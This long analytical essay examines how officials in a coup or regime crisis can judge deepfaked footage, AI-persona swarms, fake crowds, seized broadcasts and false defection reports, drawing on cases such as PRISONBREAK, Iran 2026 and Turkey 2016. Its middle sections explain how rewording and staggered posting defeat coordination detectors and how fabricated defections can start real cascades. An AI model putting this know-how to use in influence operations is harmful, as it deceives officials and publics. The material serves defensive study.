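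Neither camera signatures nor AI watermarks can show that a scene was spontaneous. If plotters make a general read a statement at gunpoint and film it with a signing camera, the signature will be valid and the footage will contain no AI watermark. The same is true if they film a crowd of paid extras, or if soldiers who hold one gate of a palace film it as though they held the whole building.

### What AI adds to older forgery

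People could imitate voices and stage scenes long before AI. Chandra and colleagues found that they couldn't reliably tell AI speech from that of a highly skilled human impersonator. In 2024, Groh and colleagues found that participants had more trouble recognising fake speeches voiced by AI than the same fakes voiced by actors.

AI has most clearly changed the volume and price of fabrications. In January 2024, tens of thousands of American voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in a primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, a magician made the recording for $150, using a service that cost as little as $5 a month. Shykula and colleagues needed about 440 hours of processor time to make 1,626 video clips, and the fastest model took three minutes per clip.

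AI also makes it practical to write a different message for each recipient. A forger who wanted to persuade 200 officers once had to send most of them the same leaflet or broadcast. With a language model and access to personnel files or stolen messages, the forger could now mention each officer's unit, his debts or a friend who had supposedly changed sides. Few officers would see the same text, so they would be less likely to notice a common source.

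People could once check for a recording by asking a question it couldn't answer, but AI fakes can now converse live. Deshmukh and colleagues cite a fraud in which criminals used real-time video impersonation to take tens of millions of dollars from a multinational company. Barrington and colleagues' advice to keep a caller talking may still help, but they tested it on recordings, and the caller may now be an AI system that can answer.

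In a regime crisis, AI's most important contribution to deception is probably the ability to make many fakes agree. One system could invent a timeline and produce a video, a radio message, a written order and dozens of eyewitness accounts that fit it. Human deception teams could do this too, but they needed many people, any of whom might make a mistake or reveal the deception.

An official can still use knowledge that an AI lacks, such as what two officers said to each other on a walk ten years ago, if neither ever wrote it down or repeated it near a microphone. Codes agreed in advance can be useful for the same reason. But shared history offers less protection than it seems to, because colleagues record much of it in messages that someone can steal.

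An AI can't walk into an office, hand over a document or stand beside a tank. It can pay people to do these things or trick them into it, but an official can question each of them, and any of them may confess.

A forger also can't prepare for witnesses it doesn't know about. A fabricated video of a captured ministry may match every public account and still conflict with what a cleaner inside the building saw. The cleaner's account helps only if the official can reach the cleaner, so cutting telephone lines may help the forger as much as improving the video.

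### Can inspection carry the burden of proof?

The earlier example shows how much inspection could help. In it, an official gives the challenger a 20% chance of winning and watches for a signal that a forger has made almost worthless. Suppose the signal reaches him as a video, and he counts it only if it passes inspection.

| How he inspects the video | Challenger's chance of winning if the video passes |
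|---|---|
| No inspection | 23% |
| By eye, as accurately as Shykula and colleagues' participants | 31% |
| With a detector that is right about 78% of real and fake videos alike | 47% |
| With a detector as accurate as Neural Defend was on images | 79% |
| No forger, so no inspection needed | 83% |

Inspection could therefore nearly restore the signal's value, but only if the official had an excellent detector and good reason to believe it worked on this kind of file. The evidence from 2026 doesn't give him that reason, because detectors that did well on one collection often failed on the next. Even a perfect detector would pass a genuine recording of a staged scene.

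Inspection is more useful for rejecting a recording than for confirming one. There are strong grounds to distrust a supposedly untouched video of a captured palace if it carries a valid AI watermark or shows a building that had already burned down. A viewer's feeling that something looks fake is much weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 2 in Shykula and colleagues' experiment, and an official who rejects material on that basis will discard a good deal of true evidence.

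Besides examining their own files for signs of AI, Chandra and colleagues decided which were fake by searching for the original source, checking whether it was trustworthy and reading the work of professional fact-checkers. They left out the files they couldn't classify. An officer may have to act before anyone can trace a video. Until it has been traced, he should treat it as weak evidence, however real it looks.

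## Do online crowds show that a population has turned?

Officers watch crowds to judge how much force the government would need to stay in power and whether soldiers would agree to use it. Police can clear a few hundred protesters with batons, but clearing a hundred thousand may take gunfire. Some of the soldiers ordered to shoot may have relatives in the square. A colonel who expects his men to refuse has a good reason to keep them in barracks.

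Crowds also matter to coup plotters. Johnson and Thyne (2018) argue in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty* that protests show a regime has lost legitimacy, help plotters coordinate, and make foreign governments less likely to punish a coup. They expected these effects to be strongest when protests are peaceful or close to the capital.

### Accounts, footage and people

Reports that "the people have turned" often mix up three kinds of evidence.

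| What the official sees | What it shows if genuine | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of hostile posts | Many people will write something against the government | Accounts and a language model |
| A video of a full square | Many people came to one place at one time | A video generator, or old footage from another country |
| A full square, in person | Many people will give up their time and risk arrest | Thousands of people, whom someone must pay or compel |

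Generating a video of a million marchers takes about as much effort as generating one of a hundred, whereas staging a march with real people takes more effort the larger it is. Even genuine posts are weaker evidence that a population has turned than a genuine march is, because someone who complains anonymously from home may never go out to face the police.

### PRISONBREAK

*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), published by Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, documents a covert campaign that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The campaign, which the researchers named PRISONBREAK, used more than 50 X accounts that posed as ordinary Iranians. Nearly all the accounts were created in 2023, but they posted almost nothing until January 2025.

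On 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked Iran, the network shared pictures of burning military vehicles and unrest. Two days later it posted videos of people queuing at cash machines and starting to riot. At least two showed signs of AI generation. From 20 to 22 June its accounts urged people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight each evening, and posted at least nine videos of neighbourhoods supposedly doing so. Almost none showed anyone shouting. Some were other people's recordings from days earlier, and in others the operators had added the sound of chanting to unrelated pictures. The operators could fake this crowd without AI because viewers expected only to hear it.

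Between 11:17 and 12:18 local time on 23 June, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where the government holds political prisoners. At 12:05 one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison entrance, and several international news outlets republished it as real. From 12:36 the network called on people to go to Evin and free the prisoners, telling them the area was safe.

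Confirming the strike wouldn't have exposed this fake, because Israel really was bombing the prison. An official who checked might even have trusted the account more the next time it posted.

Fittarelli and colleagues are highly confident that the accounts were fake and coordinated. About half had registered with the same obscure email domain, at least three quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site, and activity matched Middle Eastern working hours. They say they can't conclusively attribute the operation, but they consider an Israeli government agency or its contractor most likely, mainly because hardly anyone without advance knowledge of the strikes could have prepared and posted the material in time. They consider an American agency less likely and any other government unlikely.

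The network's measured reach was modest. The balcony videos drew 20,000 to 60,000 views each. One call to go to Evin got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, but the others got very few views. The operators inflated their figures by resharing one another's posts and placing them in large discussion groups. The researchers examined 83 accounts that had reshared a post from a related profile and found that 70 looked like accounts that sell engagement. All 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK.

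The campaign failed to bring Iranians to the prison. It may still have persuaded some of them, since security forces took control of the area the same afternoon and could have kept people away. But an official who used the number of views to forecast turnout would have been badly wrong.

### Iran's protests in January 2026

Real crowds filled Iranian streets six months later. *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026) describes the protests as the largest since the Islamic Republic was founded in 1979. Rights groups counted at least 3,428 dead in the crackdown. The government shut down almost all internet and telephone service, so little genuine footage got out.

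People on both sides, many of them abroad, filled the gap left by the internet shutdown with fabrications. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, identified seven AI-generated videos with about 3.5 million views between them. In one, women smash a van belonging to the Basij, the paramilitary force that was suppressing the protests. Supporters of the government shared AI videos of huge counter-protests. The National's *Fake AI videos of Iran protests fill void left by internet shutdown* (2026) describes visible mistakes in the Basij video, such as glass appearing from nowhere and a person sitting unmoved inside the van.

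NewsGuard's total covers only the videos it identified. DW's *Fact check* (2026) examined another, in which a vast crowd marched at night by the light of their phones. Its creator said on Instagram that she had made it with AI because the protests inspired her, and her post drew more than 60 million views. Other people downloaded the video and shared it without her disclosure. Some misleading clips didn't use AI. One of a man tearing down an "Iranian" flag came from Nepal, and another of a supposed protest in Iran came from Greece.

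An officer who learned that the video of the phone-light march was fake would have been wrong to conclude that the streets were empty. He should usually return to the estimate he held before he saw the video. He should go lower only if he has reason to think the forgers would have used real footage if they had any, and a blackout removes most of that reason.

A blackout also makes the remaining footage less trustworthy. Suppose people would normally share 900 genuine clips of a protest and 100 fakes. If a shutdown stops 95% of the genuine clips but none of the fakes, which come from abroad, 45 genuine clips remain beside 100 fakes, and the genuine share falls from 90% to 31%. Officials can also mistake genuine material for fakes. *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026) records a growing number of false claims that accurate reports are AI-made.

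### Networks of AI personas

PRISONBREAK seems to have needed a team of people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a campaign that would need very few. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. One operator could run thousands of these personas. If they joined different communities and appeared to reach the same view independently, readers might mistake them for a majority.

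Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and they cite a study that gives reason for doubt. It found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from the 2016 Russian operation on Twitter, and it detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could overcome some of that operation's limits, such as its cost and slow experimentation. But cheaper posts won't help much if they still reach only a small group.

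There is some experimental evidence that AI agents can organise themselves. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network of 50 agents, 10 of which were told to promote a candidate and a hashtag. Some groups of 10 knew only the goal, some also knew who their teammates were, and some held regular votes on strategy. Knowing their teammates made the agents coordinate almost as strongly as voting did. All the "voters" were also AI agents, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would follow.

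### Finding the coordination

Astroturfing is an organised campaign whose participants pose as ordinary citizens acting independently. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, looked for it in the behaviour of groups of accounts. They expected hired workers to put in little effort when unsupervised, copying one another's messages and posting during office hours. They linked any two accounts that posted or reshared the same message within a minute of each other. On average, this method identified 74% of the accounts in campaigns that Twitter had exposed. In the Russian campaign aimed at Americans, it identified more than 80%, while flagging about 1% of ordinary users.

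A campaign that uses a language model doesn't need this shortcut, because the model can reword its messages. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how such rewording affects detection. They collected messages from 195 real Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, then added invented campaigns, usually of ten channels, written by a language model. The figures below are AUCs, so guessing would score 50%.

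| What the detector looks for | Campaign that makes no effort to hide it | Campaign that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 100% | 36–53% when each channel rewords the message |
| Posts at the same moment | 95–97% | 42–54% when posting is spread over six hours |
| Similar meaning, in any wording | 100% with four campaign posts per channel a day | 87–94% with one vaguer post a day |

The last figure looks better than it is. Of the ten channels the best detector ranked most suspicious, on average at most one belonged to the quiet campaign. To catch 80% of the campaign channels in the hardest version, the detector also had to flag about 17% of the real ones. With 10 campaign channels among 195 real ones, it would correctly flag 8 channels and wrongly flag about 32.

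The detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and its allies, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones, although some of these groups were small. It tended to flag channels that repeat the same news agencies or official outlets. In a regime crisis, a security chief who relied on such a tool could dismiss a genuine movement as fake because its members were sharing the same news.

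Many operators still don't hide their coordination. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) reports real campaigns that relied on copied text and concentrated resharing. Looking for coordination is therefore worth trying, but finding none is weak evidence that posts are independent. Detection can also take too long. Citizen Lab published its findings on PRISONBREAK nearly four months after the Evin strike.

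### Have online crowds changed what officials do?

The reports on PRISONBREAK and the January protests give counts of views and likes but don't identify any officer who held back or changed sides because of a fabricated crowd. The evidence that officials respond to such material comes from ordinary politics.

In the experiment closest to this question, *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave showed Belgian politicians television news items about a protest and varied the protest's features. The number of protesters and their unity had the greatest influence on what politicians thought, even though they saw the crowd only in a news item. *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, a separate experiment with 1,003 local politicians, found that peaceful protests drew the most responsive reactions, while size mainly affected a party's agenda. Neither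 experiment tested how people judge a crowd when a mistake could get them killed.

Officials also respond to AI-written letters. Researchers sent 32,398 emails, some written by people and some by AI, to about 7,200 American state legislators (Brookings, *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*). The legislators answered 17.3% of the human emails and 15.4% of the AI ones (Blackwood 2023, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*). But a reply takes a few minutes, and the researchers didn't measure how the legislators voted.

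A vote in California is more suggestive. In June 2025 the air-quality board for the Los Angeles region rejected rules to discourage gas heaters by 7 votes to 5, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools, generated the emails. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, three knew nothing about the emails. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign.

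GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint from the *Los Angeles Times*, cites agency insiders who thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The headline goes further than the evidence, since almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the group claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying comparable rules, but its influence is similarly uncertain.

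So fabricated opinion can get officials' attention, and it may have changed the result of a close vote. An officer has far more to lose than a member of an air-quality board, which should make him more careful. But he also has less time to check, and he may need only weak evidence to decide to stay in barracks.

### Crowds that are hard to fake

A crowd is better evidence the longer it lasts, because each extra day gives officials another chance to go and look. A forger can invent one evening's march after it has supposedly ended, but would find it much harder to invent an occupation of the main square that officials could check the next morning.

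Officials can also ask witnesses who have no connection with one another. To check PRISONBREAK's balcony chants, an officer in Tehran could have opened his window at eight o'clock, then telephoned people in other districts. If a third of neighbourhoods were chanting and he reached ten people in districts chosen at random, the chance that none of them had heard anything would be about 2%. Ten people who heard nothing would be strong evidence against a citywide protest but poor evidence against a small one, because if only one neighbourhood in twenty were chanting, all ten would miss it about 60% of the time. An officer's friends and relatives may live in unusually loyal districts, so he would do better to include a driver, a nurse and a conscript's mother.

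Large protests also disrupt things that people measure for other reasons. Buses stop running, factories miss shifts, shops close and hospitals fill. The most useful measures are those an official can see for himself, such as how many of his own clerks came to work, because someone could alter a figure on a screen. Disruption can also have other causes. If a government shuts down the internet, some people will be unable to work whether or not they support a strike.

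Even a real crowd may not mean the government will fall. The Iranian protests of January 2026 were enormous, and security forces still killed thousands of people. An officer trying to predict whether soldiers will obey needs to know how they behave when they face the crowd.

### Hired and compelled crowds

People in a street crowd may have been paid or ordered to come. At $20 a day, hiring 2,000 people for one day costs $40,000. Hiring 100,000 for ten days costs $20 million, and any of them might reveal who paid. A large crowd that stays for days is less likely to have been hired, especially if the police are shooting at it.

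Governments can assemble crowds more cheaply by putting pressure on their own employees and providing buses. Pro-government rallies in Iran in January 2026 were real and easy to verify, but Farhad Souzanchi, who edits an Iranian fact-checking site, told DW that the authorities had arranged them, with placards, protection and transport. Such a rally is evidence that the government can still organise people and that they still fear refusing, but it is poor evidence of what they believe. In Bucharest on 21 December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu's government assembled a huge crowd to cheer him on live television. Part of the crowd began to boo, and he fled the capital the next day.

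A hired crowd can also attract people whom nobody has paid. In August 1953, the American and British intelligence services failed in their first attempt to remove Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. On 19 August, demonstrators marched through Tehran in support of the shah. American money had helped recruit some of them, although historians disagree about how many. Other civilians joined, then soldiers and police, and by evening troops with tanks had overrun Mosaddegh's house. An officer who learned about the money that morning and therefore dismissed the crowd would have misjudged who was going to win.

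## Does a public announcement still show who holds power?

The crowd in Tehran also captured the radio station that afternoon, and General Fazlollah Zahedi, the shah's choice to replace Mosaddegh, went on the air as prime minister. Hardly anyone could have made that announcement on national radio without first getting armed men past the guards, so his broadcast was evidence of who held the building, which the words alone would not have been.

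### Why plotters seized the radio station

A national broadcast creates common knowledge among the garrisons, which Singh considers its main advantage over social media. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups*, he gave the example of Juan Guaidó, the Venezuelan opposition leader, who was trying to win over the army. An officer who saw Guaidó's tweet couldn't tell how many other officers had seen it. Few officers were likely to follow his account, because military intelligence might punish them for it. Even a viral post spreads more slowly than a broadcast, and coups happen in hours.

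In Ghana in April 1967, Lieutenant Samuel Arthur drove into Accra with about 120 soldiers, took the radio station and announced that the ruling junta had fallen. According to The Strategy Bridge, Singh thinks the attempt nearly succeeded because it created a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from resisting. Listeners could correctly infer from the announcement that Arthur's men held the station, but not that they held much else. Loyal officers arrested Arthur and his men.

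Even when a broadcast reliably showed who held the radio station, an official had to ask how many soldiers it takes to capture one. If 120 soldiers are enough, the broadcast rules out one person with a transmitter but not a mutiny by a single army company.

Edward Luttwak conceded in *Coup d'État* (2016) that plotters can no longer expect to gain much from seizing a broadcasting station, partly because even a very small country may have a dozen broadcasters.

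### Turkey, 15–16 July 2016

Part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan on a Friday night in July 2016. Gunfire broke out in Ankara at about 10:50 p.m. local time, according to The National's *Timeline of Turkey's failed coup*. By 11:05 Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım had said on live television that a group within the military was attempting a coup, according to KSL's *How Turkey's failed coup unfolded, hour by hour*. At about 11:25, after the government's announcement, television channels reported a statement, supposedly from the armed forces, that the military had taken power to protect the democratic order.

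The plotters also sent units a written martial-law directive through the military's own message system, with lists of officers who were to take over commands and provinces. A commander who checked only which system the order came through would have accepted it. He might have learned more by phoning some of the listed officers, who hadn't necessarily agreed to be named. He couldn't have asked the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, because soldiers took Akar hostage at 11:30, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Timeline of Turkey's failed coup attempt*.

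At 12:13 a.m., soldiers in the studios of the state broadcaster, TRT, made the newsreader Tijen Karaş read a declaration on air that imposed martial law and a curfew in the name of a "Peace at Home Committee." Four minutes earlier, according to the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah (2017), military helicopters had opened fire on the intelligence service's headquarters, and its guards were shooting back. An official who knew about that battle had good reason to doubt that the army had already taken control.

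Erdoğan's whereabouts were unclear, and there were rumours on Twitter that he was in a plane over Germany, asking for asylum. At 12:26 he appeared on the private channel CNN Türk by video call. The presenter, Hande Fırat, held her phone up to the camera and put a microphone to the phone. He said that a minority in the military was acting outside the chain of command, and urged people to go into the streets. Daily Sabah reported that crowds began gathering within minutes.

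Accounts still differ on where Erdoğan was during his televised call. Daily Sabah reports that he left the resort of Marmaris at 12:11, while Hürriyet Daily News' *Anatomy of a failed coup attempt* places him there during the call. The call showed viewers that he was alive, free and still giving orders, without revealing his location to the plotters.

Soldiers then raided CNN Türk and took it off the air. Police detained them with the help of a crowd outside, and the channel resumed broadcasting, according to Yeni Şafak's *July 15 Coup Attempt 5. Repelling the putschists and operations* (2016). The commander of the First Army, Ümit Dündar, regained control of Istanbul's main airport. Early on Saturday, CNN Türk showed dozens of the plotters' soldiers surrendering on the Bosphorus bridge.

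Singh gave his explanation to the American radio programme On the Media a few days later. Plotters who seize the main stations also have to shut down the rest, and these plotters left CNN Türk running until after the president had used it. They also had a newsreader read their unsigned statement, so viewers saw no general staking his life on success. Singh contrasted this with Spain in 1981, when King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and medals to oppose a coup. Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the coup. He also took the bloodshed in Turkey as a sign that the plotters were weak, since strong plotters rarely need to shoot much.

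The Strategy Bridge treats Turkey as evidence against Singh, because soldiers captured TRT, CNN Türk and a newspaper and still lost. The order of events weakens that objection, because the soldiers reached CNN Türk only after it had aired Erdoğan's call. But the plotters might have lost even if CNN Türk had been off the air all night. The prime minister had denounced the coup on live television 80 minutes before the call, and *Anatomy of a failed coup attempt* describes the recapture of the airport as a turning point.

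Singh's advice to look for faces and names was sound in 2016, but AI has since made both easy to fake. Akar later testified that his captors had asked him to read out their declaration and that he refused. Plotters in the same position today could broadcast a synthetic Akar reading it on a real channel. Viewers would recognise his face, and Akar could not publicly object while he was held captive.

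### Announcements by people who hold nothing

In December 2025 a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso used AI to make a news report announcing a coup in France. The report came from "Live 24", a channel that doesn't exist. A reporter stood in front of the Eiffel Tower, with police lights flashing and a helicopter overhead, and said that an unnamed colonel was leading a coup and that President Emmanuel Macron might have been deposed. The video was viewed 13 million times, according to Nordstrom (2025). On 14 December an African head of state, whom Macron didn't name, wrote to ask him what was happening in France.

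Macron's staff asked Meta, which owns Facebook, to remove the video. The company at first refused, saying the video didn't break its rules, and on the morning of 17 December it was still online with a small label warning that it might be digitally altered. The teenager then deleted it after French journalists contacted him, according to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025). He had earned seven euros, and said his main aim was advertising money, although he also wanted "to scare people".

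Nobody needed to hold a building to make this announcement, and it still worried a president. It might not have persuaded a French colonel, who could have looked out of his window or telephoned a colleague in Paris. It also had the weaknesses that Singh saw in the Turkish declaration, since the coup leader was anonymous and the reporter cited "unofficial information". The video had been online for five days when the African leader wrote to Macron, and by then every major news organisation would have been covering a real coup in France.

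Writing to Macron was a sensible check, but it depended on him being free to answer. A colonel who had seized the presidential palace might also have had Macron's phone. According to heise online's *Fake news about coup*, the message came through Facebook, so a text reply alone would have shown only that someone had access to the account.

Other forgers have impersonated real people. In August 2026 Nigeria's Defence Headquarters disowned an AI-generated video in which the chief of the defence staff, General Olufemi Oluyede, appeared to make partisan political statements. The Guardian Nigeria's *DHQ raises alarm over AI video linking CDS to politics* reports that the headquarters told the public to rely on its official channels, including its X account. Twelve days earlier, it had said it was still trying to regain full control of that account after an attempted breach, according to Peoples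 Gazette's *DHQ warns against fake posts after attempted X account breach* (2026). Two days after the denial, someone tried to break into the Nigerian Army's account as well. Hackers also got into Iranian media in 2026. An official channel is therefore a poor way to check whether an official statement is genuine.

Honest denials can also confuse people. In June, the headquarters had disowned another video of the military's leaders. Obi, in *Defence Headquarters Debunks Fake Video Misrepresenting CDS Oluyede*, identified the defence chief portrayed in the video as Oluyede. The Guardian Nigeria's *Defence HQ debunks AI-generated video of Gwabin* identified the defence chief as his predecessor, Christopher Gwabin Musa, and described Oluyede as head of the army. Reports of the same denial therefore disagreed about who commanded the armed forces.

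Forgers faked a call for surrender by Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelensky in 2022 and have since turned to less prominent people. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated videos in which two Ukrainian members of parliament seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). A month earlier, a deepfake video showed Yevhen Karas, who commands a drone regiment, saying that Ukraine "doesn't need help from Poland". Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Russia spread AI-generated deepfake video aimed at sowing Poland-Ukraine discord* (2026) reports that the video spread through a TikTok account imitating a Ukrainian outlet that covers the drone forces.

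Less prominent figures are in some ways easier to fake. Most viewers have rarely heard a regimental commander speak, and few would notice if he said nothing in public for the next two days. A call for peace talks is also easier to believe from a legislator, who can make one without the whole government having changed its mind. But the reports from Nigeria and Ukraine don't identify any soldier who disobeyed an order or left his post because of these videos.

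### What can an appearance still prove?

An announcement is better evidence when a known person makes it live, at a known place, in front of witnesses an official can question. In May 2025 social media users spread a rumour that soldiers had overthrown and arrested President Alassane Ouattara of Ivory Coast. The accompanying video was real, but it showed forces loyal to Ouattara arresting his predecessor in 2011. The day after the rumour spread, Ouattara chaired his weekly cabinet meeting, according to the fact-checking organisation DUBAWA. A forger could fake a video of such a meeting, but an official in Abidjan could ask a minister, or a minister's driver, whether it had taken place.

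Where a leader speaks can add an index to the message, much as the radio station once did. A few hours after his video call, Erdoğan landed at the Istanbul airport that the plotters had closed earlier that night and spoke to the crowd there. He could hardly have done so if they still held it. He also revealed his location to his enemies, which would have been too dangerous for a leader with no loyal troops nearby, so a signal like this comes close to separating likely winners from likely losers.

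A public appearance still doesn't prove victory, because a leader may control one airport and lose the country. New rulers can stage appearances too. After soldiers took power in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, national television showed General Horta Inta-A being sworn in as transitional president for one year. Officials could check the name, face and date from the ceremony against a rival story on TikTok, which claimed that the army had appointed a president for three years.

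A live exchange was better evidence in 2016 than it is now that a leader was really speaking. The Express Tribune's *Mr President?* (2016) recounts the awkward start of Erdoğan's call, in which he and the presenter, Hande Fırat, exchanged greetings before he began his statement. A recording could not have responded to her like that, but an AI fake now could. Fırat saw only a face on a phone, and a presenter in her position today would have little more evidence than her viewers that the caller was real.

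A reporter in the same room is a much better witness. Officials can have more confidence if reporters from rival organisations are there, shake the general's hand and ask him questions his staff couldn't have prepared for. Even then, he may be speaking under duress. Karaş was a real newsreader at her usual desk, but she was reading what armed men had given her. It therefore helps to know whether the general could leave the building afterwards.

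People will disbelieve some genuine videos, as in Gabon in 2019, when many thought a video of their ailing president was fake. A leader who can appear in person has less need to prove that a video is real.

### When nobody denies it

Plotters often name commanders who have supposedly joined them, and an official who hears no denial may conclude that the list is accurate. The silence is stronger evidence if those commanders could have denied a false claim and would have wanted to.

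Suppose an announcement names five commanders. None of them will deny it if it is true, but if it is false, each has some chance, independent of the others, of publicly denying it within the hour.

| Situation | Each commander's chance of denying a false claim | Chance that all five stay silent if it is false | Likelihood ratio of the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones and broadcasters work, and commanders speak up | 60% | 1% | 98 |
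| Telephones and broadcasters work, but most commanders wait to see who wins | 20% | 33% | 3 |
| Communications are down | 5% | 77% | 1.3 |

An hour's silence is very strong evidence in the first situation and almost none in the last. An official who expects commanders to speak up but thinks there is a one-in-four chance they have been cut off should use a ratio of about 5, because a blackout would silence them all at once.

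The second row is probably closest to a real coup. A commander who hasn't joined the plotters may still avoid annoying them until he knows whether they will win. At a ratio of 3, the doubtful officer from the earlier example wouldn't join the challenger, but he would stay in barracks if he treated the list as a guide to who will win.

Either the plotters or the government may cause the silence. The plotters in Turkey captured Akar, so his failure to denounce them was not evidence that he had joined them. Social media went down for a time that night, and EBSCO notes that observers attributed the blackout to the government. A government that cuts communications to hinder plotters also makes it harder for its own loyal officers to contradict them.

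How much journalists' silence shows also depends on whether they were able to report. CJID's *Inside the Coup that Never Happened* describes a user who posted more than 110 times on X in three days during the Ivory Coast hoax. He claimed that no media outlets were covering the coup, as though this made his story more credible. Reporters in Abidjan were free to travel and file, so their silence was strong evidence that no coup had taken place. It would have been weak evidence either way if the city had had no telephones or internet.

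An AI that can fabricate a general's declaration of support can fabricate his retraction just as easily, and an official may receive both within minutes. The official can learn more by asking why the plotters haven't produced the people they named. If five commanders have joined, the plotters have good reason to put them in front of reporters together, which takes only a room and a few minutes. The Turkish plotters held a television studio, but no general appeared in it to speak for them.

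## Can false reports of defections start real ones?

A false list of defectors can come true if officers believe it and defect. Once one commander defects because of the list, the others can hear of a real defection, and a cascade may follow.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains runs of this kind with thresholds. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before he will, and it depends on what he stands to gain and lose. An officer who will join a challenger only if he thinks the challenger has at least a 69% chance of winning might reach that point after four colleagues have defected.

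Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99 for how many others must riot before they join. The person at 0 breaks a window, the person at 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person at 1, the riot ends with one broken window. Newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

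### Ten commanders

Suppose ten commanders are deciding whether to defect. Two have a threshold of 1, meaning each will defect once he believes one other commander has, and the others have thresholds of 2, 3 and so on up to 9. Nobody is willing to defect first, so nobody does. Then all ten hear and believe a false report that a commander in another province has defected. The two with a threshold of 1 defect. The commander with a threshold of 2 now counts three defectors, one of them imaginary, so he defects too, and the rest follow.

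Exposing the false report after the first two commanders have defected does not stop the cascade. Each of them needed to see only one defector, and the other is now a real one. The commander who needed to see two now sees both of them and defects as well, and the cascade continues until ten have defected.

If the thresholds are instead 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, exposing the false report can undo the defections. The report again leads all ten commanders to defect, but each now has to count the imaginary defector to reach his threshold. Once the government exposes the report, the commander with a threshold of 10 counts only nine other defectors and returns. The commander with a threshold of 9 then counts only eight, and so on until everyone has returned. If defectors can't return, exposure only stops those who haven't yet defected.

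| Thresholds | Defectors with no false report | Defectors if everyone goes on believing it | Exposed after two have moved, and they can go back | Exposed after two have moved, and they can't go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 … 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

If defectors can go back, a cascade started by a false report will last after the lie is exposed only if it includes a group whose members would each stay defected given the real number of others in the group. The commanders in the top row would have stayed defected after anything that made them move together. The two with threshold 1 might have defected together without a false report if they had been able to talk safely. A false report is therefore most dangerous in an army that is already close to defecting.

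Granovetter's simplest version leaves out the possibility of going back, which matters a great deal in a crisis. A colonel who stayed in barracks and blamed a faulty radio can resume his duties in the morning, while one who denounced the president on television can't. A government that promises not to punish anyone who returns by a certain hour keeps the cascade reversible. Threatening to shoot every deserter may frighten those who are still wavering, but it gives those who have already left a strong reason to stay away.

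A fast denial matters most when commanders who defect cannot return to the government's side. If one commander in the bottom row defects every hour and the denial takes six hours, the government loses six commanders in that time.

A forger rarely knows anyone's threshold, and one invented defection may not be enough. If four commanders have a threshold of 3 and the other six have thresholds of 4 to 9, one or two false reports have no effect, while three eventually lead all ten to defect. AI makes it easy to invent three defections with stories that support one another, but each one adds a person who might turn up and deny it. Real commanders also give more weight to the defection of a nearby tank brigade than to that of an attaché on another continent.

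### Guatemala, 1954

In 1954 the CIA set out to overthrow Guatemala's president, Jacobo Arbenz, whom the American government considered too close to the Communists. The rebel leader it chose, the exiled colonel Carlos Castillo Armas, had about 480 men, while the Guatemalan army had about 5,000.

On 1 May a new radio station, the Voice of Liberation, began broadcasting to Guatemala. Its announcers claimed to be speaking from deep in the jungle, but they had recorded the programmes in Miami. By luck, the state radio station went off the air in the middle of the month for three weeks to install a new antenna, which left the rebels' station with almost no competition.

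The invasion began on 18 June and went badly for the rebels. At Gualán, 30 soldiers fought a column of 122 rebels for 36 hours and routed it. Police and dock workers defeated the largest rebel group at Puerto Barrios, and police in El Salvador had already arrested another 60 men on their way to the border. Meanwhile, the CIA's broadcasters broke into military radio channels with stories of army defeats and announced that rebel columns were converging on the capital. Cargo planes dropped weapons over the countryside to make the army think a hidden resistance was waiting to collect them.

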